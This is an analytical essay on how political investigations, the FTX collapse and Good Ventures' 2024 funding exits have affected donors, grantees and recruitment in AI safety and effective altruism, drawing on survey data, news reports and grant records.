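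On 4 December, Pam Bondi, then attorney general, told prosecutors and federal law enforcement how to carry out these orders. In *Implementing National Security Presidential Memorandum-7*, Bondi (2025) directed agencies to refer suspected domestic terrorism to the task forces, which would "map the full network of culpable actors". The FBI and its partners were to re-examine possible cases from the past five years and identify anyone who had organised or financially sponsored the participants. They also had to compile a list of groups that might be engaged in domestic terrorism and update it every 30 days. Bondi told prosecutors to consider tax crimes where they suspected an extremist group of defrauding the IRS, a narrower instruction than critics later suggested. She added in a footnote that no investigation could rest solely on activity protected by the First Amendment.

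Neither memorandum mentions AI. Trump described anti-capitalism, anti-Christianity and extremism on migration, race and gender as among the common threads in the violence, a description that fits a typical AI safety donor poorly. But the orders to trace funding cover political violence in general. Bondi's list of offences includes arson, explosives and firearms crimes, the kinds that federal prosecutors charged after the April 2026 attack on Altman's home. If prosecutors class that attack as domestic terrorism, as they said they might, her instructions require a referral to a task force. Trump also named "anonymous chat forums" and "educational institutions" among the places where campaigns of intimidation begin, and a hostile investigator could apply those terms to a Discord server or a student society.

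In making the administration's case, Trump cited Kirk's murder, the 2024 killing of a healthcare executive, attempts to kill him and a Supreme Court justice, and a rise of more than 1,000% in attacks on immigration officers. He argued that organised campaigns were behind this violence, so police had to reach the organisers and funders before the next attack. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, compared the effort to the pursuit of terrorist networks after 9/11, according to The Daily Wire's *Trump Eyes IRS Overhaul To Go After George Soros, Leftist Donor Networks*.

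The reasoning is sound where an organisation plans and pays for violence, but most of the assassins and would-be assassins on Trump's list seem to have acted alone. Investigators who look for a network around a lone attacker will mostly find people who knew him slightly and did not help him, and then those people's funders.

Lawyers and nonprofit advisers worried more about how officials would use the memoranda than about any new law. The Georgia Center for Nonprofits' *The Organized Political Violence Memo* notes that NSPM-7 creates no legal authority but directs aggressive use of existing powers, and that its emphasis on "indirect" support could expose legitimate advocacy groups to scrutiny. A Lawfare writer argued that Bondi had quietly turned domestic terrorism powers into a standing programme, despite the usual assurances about free speech.

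### From a grant to an investigation

An inquiry into money may not weaken as it spreads, as Goffman thought stigma does, because every transfer leaves a record. Suppose an attacker belonged to a campaign group that had a grant from a small fund, which got its money from a large foundation. The public might never hear of the foundation, but an investigator with the bank records could quickly identify it. The foundation would almost certainly have committed no crime, since aiding a crime generally requires intending to help it succeed, but it would still have to hire lawyers, produce documents and explain itself to its board.

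Losing a tax exemption would be worse, because the organisation would owe tax and its donors could no longer deduct their gifts. The IRS normally has to carry out a detailed audit and give formal notice before revoking an exemption, and the organisation can go to court. But under section 501(p) of the tax code, added in 2003, the exemption stops at once if the president identifies the organisation in an executive order as supporting or engaging in terrorism.

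In November 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had been working for months on an executive order to label nonprofits as terrorist groups, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Weighing Executive Order to Label Disliked Nonprofits as ‘Terrorist’ Groups*. An organisation could not contest the designation on tax grounds and would probably have to sue to show that it had no terrorist links, according to the Journal, quoted in The UnPopulist's *Trump Eyes an Executive Order to Brand Nonprofits as Terrorist Organizations*. The White House called discussion of the order speculative, and the draft may never reach the president, according to UA.News' *US considers order against nonprofits*. IRS officials had also discussed a quicker audit for organisations whose leaders were under indictment. Freedom Bunker reports that the agency's lawyers questioned the proposal's legal rigour and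 that the agency had not adopted it.

Federal law limits political use of the IRS. Section 7217 of the tax code makes it a crime for the president, the Treasury secretary or their staff to ask the agency to audit a particular taxpayer, as House Democrats noted in a letter (Office of Rep. Lloyd Doggett, 2026). In Mondaq's *Knock-Knock*, a former IRS fraud counsel adds that the agency's own manual bars criminal investigations based on political affiliation. These rules would protect a foundation less after an attack, because the task forces would then have a lawful reason of their own to ask about money.

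The legal risk is greatest for the largest funder. If a $1m grant to a protest group carried a one in 1,000 chance that the government would freeze all the donor's grants for a year, a funder that gives $5m a year would expect to lose $5,000 in grants. One that gives $400m would expect to lose $400,000, or 40% of the value of the grant. The probability is invented, but larger funders risk more whenever the penalty applies to all of a donor's grants and not just one. A field that relies on a few large donors therefore depends most on the one with the strongest reason to avoid its riskier groups.

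### The plans for named nonprofits

On 27 August 2026 the New York Post reported that Treasury officials were reviewing the tax exemptions of several left-leaning organisations, including George Soros's Open Society Foundations, the Southern Poverty Law Center (a civil rights group) and the Council on American-Islamic Relations. According to the Post, members of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's "inner circle" were drafting a "blueprint" for revocations, and officials wanted much of the work done before the November midterm elections. The American Prospect's *Trump Weaponizes IRS Against Liberal Nonprofits* (2026) lists other targets, including MediaJustice and a large service workers' union. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says the leaked plan also included civil penalties and "massive back payments". The Post relied on three unnamed sources, as Common Dreams noted, so its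 story is at most evidence of what officials intended.

Senators Ron Wyden and Raphael Warnock replied in a letter on 2 September (Senate Finance Committee, 2026). They demanded the blueprint and the names of the officials who recommended organisations for review. They also asked what counts as financing violence "indirectly", including how much a charity must know and how substantial its support must be. AI safety funders would need the same answer to judge the risk of funding a campaign group. The senators recalled that Republicans insisted on politically neutral tax administration after a 2013 controversy over the IRS's treatment of conservative groups. Frank Bisignano, the agency's chief executive, had testified earlier that year that the IRS had "never" acted on Trump's statements about his opponents.

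There is firmer evidence that the IRS had begun to act under NSPM-7. According to an internal status report, which the New York Times obtained and Freedom Bunker summarises, between March and July 2026 the agency's criminal unit opened at least four investigations, referred at least four tax-exempt groups for audit and worked on nine grand juries. The report does not name the targets. After protesters clashed with immigration officers at a detention centre in Newark, IRS officials searched the payment records of people police had arrested and of businesses the officials believed were funding the protests. An IRS spokesman said the unit was working with the FBI to investigate those who "may be funding domestic terrorism or political violence". Newark is the clearest example so far of officials responding to a violent incident by looking for donors.

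In April 2026 a grand jury indicted the Southern Poverty Law Center for fraud over its payments to informants inside extremist groups. Prosecutors accuse it of misleading its donors about where their money went, and it denies the charges. The case is less relevant than it first appears, because a foundation whose grantee had a violent member would face a different accusation.

Evidence that any of this changed foundations' giving is hard to find. Devex's *Trump's scrutiny of nonprofits escalates, with Soros' OSF at the center* described American philanthropies as on edge after the Justice Department told prosecutors to draft plans for investigating Soros's foundations, on possible charges as serious as racketeering and support for terrorism. The Council on Foundations, a membership body for grantmakers, summarized both memoranda section by section in *Presidential Memorandum*. The former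 IRS counsel advised nonprofits to keep a master log of their grant agreements and board minutes, and to run their affairs as though they could face criminal charges. Such preparation costs money and may make boards more cautious, but it doesn't show that they refused anyone a grant.

Better figures won't be available until American foundations report their 2026 grants in their annual tax filings, most of which are due between May and November 2027. Even those filings won't show the applications that nervous programme officers discouraged.

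### Requests to investigate AI advocacy

Members of Congress asked for inquiries into the money behind AI advocacy in 2026, but they focused mainly on China and data centres. *Investigations of US Nonprofits*, a tracker run by the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law, lists several of these requests. In June the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked for a briefing on foreign campaigns to slow American AI development, and Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate. In September the House science committee wrote to the Sierra Club and other environmental groups about their foreign funders. Two other committees asked the IRS to examine nonprofits that they accused of spreading Chinese disinformation against data centres. Several of the requests concerned groups that Neville Roy Singham, a businessman based in Shanghai, allegedly funds.

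In July, six House members led by Lance Gooden sent the Justice Department a broader request, asking whether any organisation engaged in public advocacy on AI infrastructure or export controls should register as a foreign agent (Office of Rep. Gooden, 2026). They named Singham's network and no AI safety funder. But some AI safety policy groups work on export controls, and two of the field's larger funders, Tallinn and Macroscopic, are European. Foreign money alone does not make a group a foreign agent, though it might be enough to prompt a similar letter.

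No public record up to December 2026 shows a formal investigation of an AI safety funder. This is much stronger evidence about Congress, which announces most of its inquiries, than about the IRS, which must keep taxpayers' affairs confidential and whose targets under NSPM-7 remain unknown. Lubin's *Trump team preparing to install 'allies' at the IRS* (October 2025) relayed a report that a senior IRS official was drawing up a list of potential targets that included major Democratic donors. Moskovitz has given heavily to Democratic campaigns, but nothing public suggests that he was on the list.

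The risk from Congress should fall in 2027. Hendrix and Jackson (2026) report in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* that Democrats won both chambers in the midterms and take over the power to issue subpoenas on 3 January. The investigation plans Hendrix and Jackson had collected by 1 December concerned companies such as Google and Nvidia. The IRS and the Justice Department, however, will still answer to Trump.

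### The campaign against effective altruism

In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies called for slower AI development. Trump replied that fears of AI taking over were a "hoax", and his officials criticised effective altruism. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, said the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. David Sacks, a Trump adviser and former White House AI czar, described organisations linked to the movement as part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wanted tougher regulation. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric"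 to strong-arm the military.

The administration said it worried that regulation would let China overtake the United States in AI. Forlini adds that officials also feared a slowdown would hurt the stock market, which AI shares had lifted. A person could accept both of these policy arguments without disliking effective altruists.

A more personal memo circulated in the White House the following week. *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that its author was a political adviser to Trump who did not work for the White House, although other outlets called it a White House memo. The adviser claimed that the movement had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and preferred "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families", and listed Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, among its founders. Under the heading "The Anthropic knot", the adviser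 linked the company to AI safety philanthropy through Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, whose husband, Holden Karnofsky, once led Open Philanthropy.

Anthropic had been distancing itself from the movement well before the September campaign. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she did not identify with the term, and Dario Amodei has denied being a member. Their reluctance is some evidence that the label carried a stigma, but the campaign can't have caused it. They dropped the label but remained concerned about AI risk, which suggests that people can escape this sort of stigma fairly easily by describing themselves differently, though this would be harder for a grantee whose accounts show a large gift from Coefficient.

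Some of the hostility came from outside the government. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy" and "dangerous". In October, The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* criticised it from the left as a philosophy that gives the ultrarich moral cover for amassing wealth and power.

The charge also reached campuses. In The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, student journalists argued that effective altruists had used the summer's AI incidents in a premeditated effort to win support for a government-mandated slowdown. They traced connections from an open letter by AI company employees to the nonprofits that had helped organise it, and then to those nonprofits' staff and funders. Their evidence of affiliation included past jobs, political donations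 and accounts on the movement's online forum. The article names Coefficient, Longview, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute. Shared funders and past jobs show that people know each other, but they are weak evidence of a coordinated plan. First-year students deciding whether to join an AI safety reading group may not make that distinction.

### Donors and recruits after September

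The movement's leaders say the attention helped. Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement but does not direct it, told AFP that "we're on an up right now" after several difficult years and that people were now curious about the movement. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reports that he cited attendance at the movement's New York conference in mid-October, but it gives no figure, and there seems to be no public count to check the claim against.

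Even record attendance would be ambiguous, because many people book a conference weeks ahead, so some would have registered before the Defense Department's post, and most attendees already belong to the movement. A better measure would be the number of new pledges at Giving What We Can, whose members promise at least 10% of their income to effective charities. A jump or fall in the weeks after 14 September, compared with the same weeks in earlier years, would at least show a change among people making a costly decision.

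Opinion polls provide little evidence about donors. Forlini writes that hostility to AI seemed to grow after the campaign began, and cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. One poll can't establish a trend, and the AI companies' own warnings were in the news at the same time. At most, the poll suggests that the campaign had not persuaded the public to stop worrying.

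The movement's politics may explain why attacks from Trump's officials would do limited harm. About 70% of respondents to a 2024 survey of the movement leaned left, and their average age was 32. Hegseth's disapproval may make the field more appealing to many of them. Suppose that 70 of every 100 recruits lean left, and that the attacks attract 10% more of them but repel 30% of the others. The field would then get 77 recruits who lean left and 21 who do not, or 98 in all. The total would hardly change, but the share who do not lean left would fall from 30% to 21%. The field would be less able to staff a Republican administration, and the charge that it is partisan would become more accurate.

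Hostility after a killing would be unlikely to divide people this way. When one party attacks a movement, the other has a reason to defend it or at least to be curious about it. Neither party would defend a killer, so fewer sympathetic newcomers would replace the people who left. So if the 2026 campaign did little damage, that is only weak evidence that AI safety would survive an association with violence equally well.

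The timing makes any effect on donors hard to isolate. The projections for 2026 predate the campaign, and Stan had already linked the next wave of money to the AI companies' listings ten days before the slogan appeared. Curi and Caputo thought the attacks on Amodei would worry Anthropic's investors, but the listing went ahead and the shares rose. The campaign did not destroy the wealth that could fund new gifts. It may still influence how the new donors use it, since Anthropic's employees will have read the campaign's messages about shrimp and doomers before they can give away most of their shares.

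## The collapse of FTX, 2022

FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, went bankrupt on 11 November 2022, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. Hardly anyone in either party defended him, whereas Trump's officials divided opinion about effective altruism along party lines. Bankman-Fried was effective altruism's most famous donor and had just become one of AI safety's largest, so his fall is the biggest reputational shock the field has had. The effects of the reputational damage are hard to isolate, because the scandal also destroyed a lot of money and OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 days after the bankruptcy.

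### What Bankman-Fried gave

Bankman-Fried said effective altruism motivated his philanthropy (Fortune, 2022). In February 2022 his foundation launched the FTX Future Fund, which made grants and investments meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects. By August the fund had awarded about $32m to AI safety projects, though it may never have paid some of this. The largest grants included $5m to Ought, a nonprofit that was building an AI research assistant, and $1.5m to Lionel Levine of Cornell for theoretical work. The fund also gave $490,000 to ML Safety Scholars, a training programme.

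This came from a fund that had not existed a year earlier, and it was more than a quarter of the three funders' total for AI safety in 2022. Open Philanthropy gave $73m and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $7m.

In December 2022 The New York Times counted more than $530m that Bankman-Fried and his colleagues had given or promised to over 70 AI-related organisations, according to *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI*. Of this, $500m was an investment in Anthropic. Anthropic had sold shares for the money, so when FTX failed, the shares passed to the bankruptcy estate and Anthropic kept the cash. The other organisations stood to lose about $30m, close to the total on the Future Fund's own grant list and an average of a little over $400,000 each.

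### Money that vanished and money to give back

Fortune reported that the Future Fund's directors and advisers resigned within days of the collapse and said they believed the fund could not honour most of its grants. A group that had hired staff because it was promised a grant had to find the money elsewhere or let them go, even if the group had a good reputation.

Grants that charities had already received were also at risk. A bankruptcy estate can demand the return of money the company paid out, which is called a clawback. In the United States, the estate can recover some payments from the 90 days before the bankruptcy. It can also recover transfers from the previous two years or more if they were fraudulent, or if the company was insolvent and got too little in return. Gifts are easier to recover because the donor got nothing in exchange, so a charity that knew nothing of the fraud may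 still have to repay.

Effective Ventures, the umbrella charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) and the careers adviser 80,000 Hours, settled with FTX's estate for $26,786,503. According to the charity's *EV updates*, this was the full amount its British and American arms had received from FTX and the FTX foundation in 2022. The charity also said that all the settlement money came from FTX or from a donor who knew about the settlement and supported it. BERI, a nonprofit that supports university research on existential risk, also returned all its FTX funds.

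Effective Ventures had a practical reason to tell donors where the settlement money came from, since few people want to give to a charity if their gift may go to somebody else's creditors. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, faced that risk. FTX sent it at least $6.5m in 2022, and in October 2023 the FTX estate asked a court for permission to subpoena the centre's records, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). The estate claimed that the centre had not responded to requests to account for the payments voluntarily, according to crypto.news' *FTX probes $6.5m payments to Center for AI Safety*. Repaying the full $6.5m would have taken more than the entire $5.16m grant that Open Philanthropy gave the centre in November 2022, the month FTX failed.

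The FTX estate eventually collected about $70m from over 50 nonprofits across all causes, without suing any of them. *FTX examiner report*, a commentary on a court-appointed examiner's findings, reports that many recipients of less than $50,000 also got clawback letters. For a researcher living on a grant of that size, legal fees alone could be a serious expense.

An attack by a sympathiser would leave donors solvent, and grantees could keep the money they had already received. Of the three kinds of harm from FTX's collapse, only the damage to the field's reputation is a guide to the effect of violence, and it was the hardest to measure.

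### What the public noticed

*How many people have heard of effective altruism?* describes a survey of 6,130 American adults that Rethink Priorities, a research organisation within the effective altruism movement, ran in April 2022. About 19% claimed to have heard of effective altruism, but only 2.6% still seemed to know of it after the researchers checked their answers. The checks matter because people often claim to recognise things they don't. In a later survey, over 12% said they had heard of "globally neutral advocacy", a term the researchers had made up.

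A follow-up survey of 1,300 adults in October 2023, around the start of Bankman-Fried's trial, found little change in awareness of effective altruism. According to *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* (2023), 16% said they knew the term and about 3% appeared to understand it. The margin of error put the second figure between 1.7% and 4.4%, so the survey could have missed a 50% increase, but not a tripling. *Pulse 2024*, a later related survey, also found no reliable increase in awareness since the crash.

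The scandal seems to have hurt effective altruism's reputation among people who knew about both. In early 2025 Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 American adults, of whom 1–2% showed real awareness of effective altruism. About two-thirds of that group viewed it favourably. Among those who met the stricter test of awareness, people who had also heard of FTX rated it 4.4 on average, compared with 5.6 among those who had not. The gap is large, but it comes from a sample of perhaps a hundred people at most, and people who follow financial scandals may be more sceptical of movements in general. Awareness of FTX had also fallen to 16% of adults, from 19% in mid-2024.

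Most Americans had never heard of effective altruism, so the collapse of FTX could not lower their opinion of it. This offers AI safety only limited reassurance, because people who had attended elite universities were more likely to know of the movement than other graduates, and many of the field's donors, professors and recruits come from those universities.

Students, however, seem to have paid little attention. Rethink Priorities surveyed nearly 1,200 of them between November 2022 and February 2023, when the scandal was fresh. Of the 233 who had encountered effective altruism, 13 mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when asked what the term meant or where they had heard of it. But a student who knew about the scandal and thought less of the movement could have given a textbook definition without mentioning either. In May 2023, CEA polled organisers of campus groups, who were only mildly worried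 about how others on campus saw them (3.8 on a ten-point scale). Two mentioned FTX, and both said they had seen no effect. However, organisers may never hear from students who stay away from their events.

### What members of the movement did

People inside the movement reacted much more strongly. Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results* covers 1,312 people who answered questions about the crisis in December 2022. On average, their satisfaction with the community was 0.54 points lower on a ten-point scale than they remembered it being before the collapse. Among the 951 who gave both ratings, 43% were less satisfied than before and 4% were more satisfied. About 31% had lost substantial trust in the movement's leaders, and 38% said they were less likely to associate themselves with it in public.

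Many of the effective altruists surveyed blamed the movement's institutions but kept their beliefs. 58% had concerns about its central organisations because of the crisis, but only 25% had new concerns about its principles. Those who prioritised long-term risks, including AI, were less worried than those who cared most about global poverty, and less inclined to distance themselves. If this holds generally, AI safety's existing supporters are harder to drive away than effective altruists as a whole.

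*Updates on community health survey results* (Moss, Elsey and Sleegers, 2024) reports a survey of 398 people a year later. Average satisfaction was 6.77, slightly below the 6.99 of late 2022. By then 31% had stopped using the name "EA" while still promoting its ideas or projects, but only 4.3% had stopped working on any of its projects and 2.5% had stopped donating.

The survey probably understates how many people gave up, because those who leave a movement seldom answer its surveys. If one member in ten had left during the year, stopped donating and ignored the survey, the true share who had stopped donating would be about 12%. Even so, the most common response was to keep doing the same work and describe it differently.

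### Pledges, conferences and campus groups

Data on people's behaviour show a sharper change than public opinion surveys do. The first row of the table gives the number of new pledges at Giving What We Can. The earlier average is an estimate based on the organisation's statement that annual pledge growth was about 40% lower in 2023–24 than in 2020–22.

| Measure | Before the collapse | After the collapse |
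|---|---|---|
| New 10% pledges a year | About 1,250 (average, 2020–22) | About 600 (2023) |
| Newsletter subscribers, net change a month | +289 (June 2020 to November 2022) | −153 (December 2022 to September 2023) |
| Rise in donors to EA Funds from November to December | 36% (average of five years) | 6% (2022) |
| Active users of the movement's online forum, compared with a year earlier | +143% (October 2022) | No change (August 2023) |
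| Introductory courses completed at Dutch university groups | 291 (2022) | 212 (2023) |

Nearly every measure fell or stopped growing, but stigma is only one possible reason. The philosopher William MacAskill had published *What We Owe the Future* in August 2022, and the publicity pushed several of these numbers unusually high. That makes declines measured from 2022 alone look larger, such as the fall of about 70% in monthly pledges. Giving What We Can also skipped its usual pledge drive that winter, and other scandals followed in early 2023, including one over sexual misconduct. FTX's money had also paid for some of the movement's growth. The newsletter's published totals do not separate cancellations from new subscriptions, so it is unclear whether it shrank because readers cancelled in disgust, which would be stigma, or because there was less money to find new readers.

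The recovery took two to three years. People made about 900 new pledges in 2024, and Klijnstra, writing for Giving What We Can, put the 2025 figure at 1,080, which is still below the earlier average. The target for 2026 is about 1,500, which would roughly match the best year so far. Shorter trial pledges grew by 43% in 2025, according to Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation*. The organization attributes the slow years partly to the movement's slower growth and partly to its own late focus on new pledges, which began only in early 2024.

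In the first half of 2023, attendance at EA Global, effective altruism's main conference series, rose in London and fell in the San Francisco area. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) reports moderate declines across most of its programmes in 2023 and 2024, then growth of 20–25% in 2025. EA Global attendance rose from 2,294 to 2,943 that year, and one of the conferences was the largest ever held, according to CEA's *Building sustainable momentum*. CEA also revived several university groups, including Stanford's, and the groups it supports produced about 935 graduates of introductory courses, up from about 760. CEA credits a new strategy for the growth and says its spending did not rise disproportionately. The movement's reputation was evidently still good enough for outreach to work, but the recovery followed a deliberate effort by CEA.

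### Recruitment after ChatGPT

The figures above describe effective altruism. AI safety's own recruitment is harder to trace because ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022, just when the FTX scandal might have discouraged students from joining. ChatGPT had 100 million users by early February, as Hummel noted in *FTX Crash Could Factor In A.I. Safety*, and it gave students who had never thought about AI risk a reason to do so. Use of the effective altruism forum was level in 2023, but this new interest may have offset a loss caused by the scandal.

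Applications to AI safety programmes would be the most relevant data, but they are a poor test for 2022. BlueDot's courses and MATS were in their first year or two and growing from almost nothing, so outsiders have no normal level against which to measure a fall. The best substitute may be 80,000 Hours, which steers many people towards careers in AI safety. Applications for its one-to-one advice and visits to its website dipped in the first half of 2023, but over the longer run its figures held up better than most of the movement's. It also had a larger outreach team than other effective altruist organisations and kept advertising. Spending more to reach each student may hide much of the effect of stigma on recruitment.

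ChatGPT affected pledges much less than it affected AI safety, because it gave people little reason to donate a tenth of their income to malaria charities. The pledge figures are therefore better evidence of stigma than anything from AI safety, even though they concern a different decision. They suggest that up to half of pledges were lost in the first year, though the scandal caused an unknown part of that loss.

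### How other donors responded

In the week of the collapse, Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments to long-term causes, including AI safety. Holden Karnofsky, then its co-chief executive, explained that it would have to raise its bar for grants because more projects would now be competing for its money. Rejections under the higher bar were therefore due to scarce funding, though an applicant might have suspected stigma.

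Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund spent about $13m on AI safety in its first funding round of 2023, nearly twice its total for 2022. Tallinn had invested in Anthropic in the same round as Bankman-Fried, a tie that might have led a nervous donor to avoid attention for a while. He may have been replacing funding lost when FTX collapsed, or responding to ChatGPT, as others were.

In mid-2023, people who raised money for Effective Ventures' projects informally described how other large donors had responded to FTX's collapse. A couple had become more cautious about funding the movement's growth, a few had deliberately given more to make up for the lost money, and most had changed little. They said fundraising for particular causes had barely suffered. The fundraisers had an interest in sounding calm, but they did admit that community building had been hurt.

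The decline was clearer among small donors. The number giving each month through EA Funds, which pools donations and passes them on as grants, had grown every year since its launch in 2017. It began to fall in December 2022 and by September 2023 was about 20% lower than a year earlier. Hundreds of unconnected people made the same decision in the same months, which is consistent with a shared reaction to FTX's collapse, although a weak stock market could also have influenced many of them.

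No large AI safety donor is publicly known to have left because of FTX. Good Ventures narrowed its giving in 2024, but that was more than a year later and needs a separate explanation. Most large donors had the staff and contacts to check whether a grantee had known about the fraud, while someone giving $50 a month had to rely on the news.

### A donor's fraud and a sympathiser's violence

Bankman-Fried discredited a source of AI safety funding. Grantees could respond by returning the money, as Effective Ventures and BERI did, and donors who disapproved of him could support the same research with money unconnected to him. An attacker who acts out of fear of extinction discredits the cause itself. Peaceful researchers cannot distance themselves by returning a grant, because their link to the attacker is a shared belief that they still have good reasons to hold.

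Critics argued that effective altruism had encouraged Bankman-Fried to think that a large enough good could justify gambling with other people's savings. People who blame extinction rhetoric for the attack on Altman's home make a similar argument, so it is mildly encouraging that so few of the movement's members lost faith in its principles in 2022. But hardly anyone then thought that AI safety research would cause another fraud, whereas after a killing, donors might reasonably wonder whether the next public warning about AI they fund would lead another unstable young man to violence.

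The most common defence against FTX's stigma was to stop using the name "effective altruism", which people could do while carrying on with the same research. A similar defence would also work less well after violence linked to AI-risk concern, because campaigners would have to stop talking about extinction, which is part of their job.

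## Good Ventures' withdrawal from parts of its giving, 2024

In June 2024 Good Ventures, AI safety's largest donor, stopped funding some of the people around the field. No crime or scandal had forced it to, and it still had plenty of money. The sums were fairly small, but this is one of the few cases in which a donor's reasons for withdrawing are on record, because Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation made the decision, spent days explaining it in public comments.

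### The announcement

Berger (2024) announced on 14 June, in *An update from Good Ventures*, that Good Ventures would leave a handful of small areas within its existing causes and by default take on no new causes in the near term. Good Ventures said the exits made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It expected to keep increasing its giving in the remaining areas. It had already notified the grantees immediately affected, and it apologised to them.

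Good Ventures said that it had expanded quickly and that working on so many causes had "stretched us too thin". Its leaders wanted fewer strategies, ones they believed in more strongly and had time to engage with. The foundation said that it, not Open Philanthropy's staff, had made the decision, and that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work. It also said that it was very likely passing up significant opportunities to do good.

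Good Ventures published no list of the areas it would stop funding, so people in the affected fields compiled one. Most of the losses they identified were in work on wild animals and on invertebrates such as farmed shrimp and insects. Good Ventures also declined to fund research on digital minds, or whether AI systems could deserve moral consideration, and stopped funding efforts to build up the Bay Area's rationalist community.

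Rethink Priorities, whose surveys measured the damage from FTX, lost funding for its work on invertebrates and wild animals. According to *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, The Navigation Fund, another foundation, agreed to support the insect work through 2026, but other animal projects had no secure funding. Rethink Priorities also seemed to have lost significant funding for digital sentience research, though that was a speculative estimate. It had found only short-term replacements for that money.

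### Moskovitz's reasons

Moskovitz's main argument was that other resources limited him more than money did, and he listed "energy, attention, stress, political influence." Suppose a foundation gives away $500m a year and its leaders have 1,000 hours to defend its grants. A $1m grant that causes 20 hours of argument uses 0.2% of the money but 2% of the time. A donor who weighs time as well as money will drop small, controversial grants first, even if they do more good per dollar than large, uncontroversial ones.

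He also felt responsible for what his grantees did. He wrote that he couldn't know them all and couldn't divorce himself "from responsibility for them, reputationally or otherwise". He had tried removing individual problem grants, but he couldn't predict from a proposal which would later embarrass him, so he withdrew from whole areas. He said he no longer wanted to be responsible for the rationalist community, "even if it seems to have positive EV" (expected value, the good that funding it would do on average).

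Moskovitz objected partly to the people the rationalists welcomed. Many rationalists try to judge an idea separately from the reputation of the person who holds it. He thought this had become "a kind of purity test" that brought in people with fringe opinions, and he did not want to discover that he had funded a platform for someone he loathed.

Several people suggested that Moskovitz fund an independent body to make the awkward grants, to distance himself from the recipients. He had once proposed this himself, but his staff told him it was naive. He gave the example of Chesa Boudin, a controversial San Francisco district attorney. In 2019 Moskovitz's foundation funded a group for unrelated work, and the group later supported Boudin. Many people in the city came to think Moskovitz backed Boudin, though he hadn't voted for him, and a public clarification helped only a little. This is one case,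 described by Moskovitz himself, who was annoyed by it, but it suggests that a donor can attract almost as much stigma as the grantee.

Moskovitz and others dispute how far these cuts were about reputation. When a critic suggested that he and Tuna were worried about their public image and about "weird" causes, he said this was basically right, and that such causes also created problems for the wider movement. Digital minds research, for example, might lead people to think that AI safety was about conscious robots. He later withdrew his agreement because readers had taken him to mean public relations alone. He said he had cut funding where his conviction was low and the potential for pain was high. On that account, reputation was one concern among several, and was decisive only where he did not believe strongly in the work.

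Some of the exits might also have happened without any criticism of Moskovitz, because Good Ventures was close to its spending target. Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* describes the foundation as nearing the level of spending at which its founders would give away their fortune in their lifetimes. Awkward grants displaced nothing while the foundation was struggling to spend enough, but they competed with easier ones once it neared that level.

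### Lightcone Infrastructure

Lightcone Infrastructure, a Berkeley nonprofit led by Oliver Habryka, is the clearest example of the effect on a grantee. It runs LessWrong, an online forum at the centre of the rationalist community, and the AI Alignment Forum, where researchers discuss how to make AI systems do what people intend. It also owns Lighthaven, a former hotel that it rents out for conferences and fellowships.

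Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support* records two grants made in 2022, worth $4.5m over two years. *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* records a further $2.96m, of which $370,000 was an "exit grant" for Lightcone's work outside LessWrong. Open Philanthropy had therefore begun to withdraw a year before Good Ventures' announcement. Lightcone had shrunk from about $8m a year to $3m by the time it appealed to the public in late 2024. The 2024 decision ended the funding for LessWrong as well.

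Habryka estimated, very roughly, that Lightcone had lost two-thirds of its 2022 funding sources outright, a third when FTX's fund ended and a third from Open Philanthropy. Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund remained, but half of its future awards would go towards repaying help it had given Lightcone with FTX's creditors. That left Lightcone with about a sixth of its earlier support. Good Ventures' withdrawal explains the loss of only about a third of the original funding, which Lightcone might otherwise have kept.

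In late 2024 Lightcone had about $200,000 in the bank and needed $3m for the following year. Its net spending in 2025 was about $3.1m, and donations covered almost exactly that amount. Most came from private individuals, and some from Tallinn's fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund, a smaller grantmaker. Lighthaven also brought in $3.2m from customers, against costs of $3.6m.

The replacement money was less secure. Lightcone had to postpone a $1m mortgage interest payment from 2024 to 2025, and it now has to appeal to the public for money every year. It needed about $2m for 2026, and Habryka expected to close the organisation if it raised less than $1.4m. By June 2026 its fundraising page showed about $1.46m, though the page may not include every gift.

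There is fairly good evidence that Lightcone lost its grant for reasons other than its results. In 2020 Open Philanthropy asked about 200 people doing promising work on catastrophic risks what had helped them. It calculated that LessWrong had cost $46 per unit of impact, compared with $88 for the careers adviser 80,000 Hours. Eli Rose, who handled some of Lightcone's grants at Open Philanthropy, said LessWrong had been strongly positive for AI safety, but noted that the survey was bad at finding people whom the forum had harmed or put off. He thought additional money might do less for Lightcone than for other grantees, and said Open Philanthropy had not decided whether to renew its support when Good Ventures' exit settled the question. Habryka therefore goes too far in claiming that Lightcone was an obviously excellent grant lost to a donor's discomfort.

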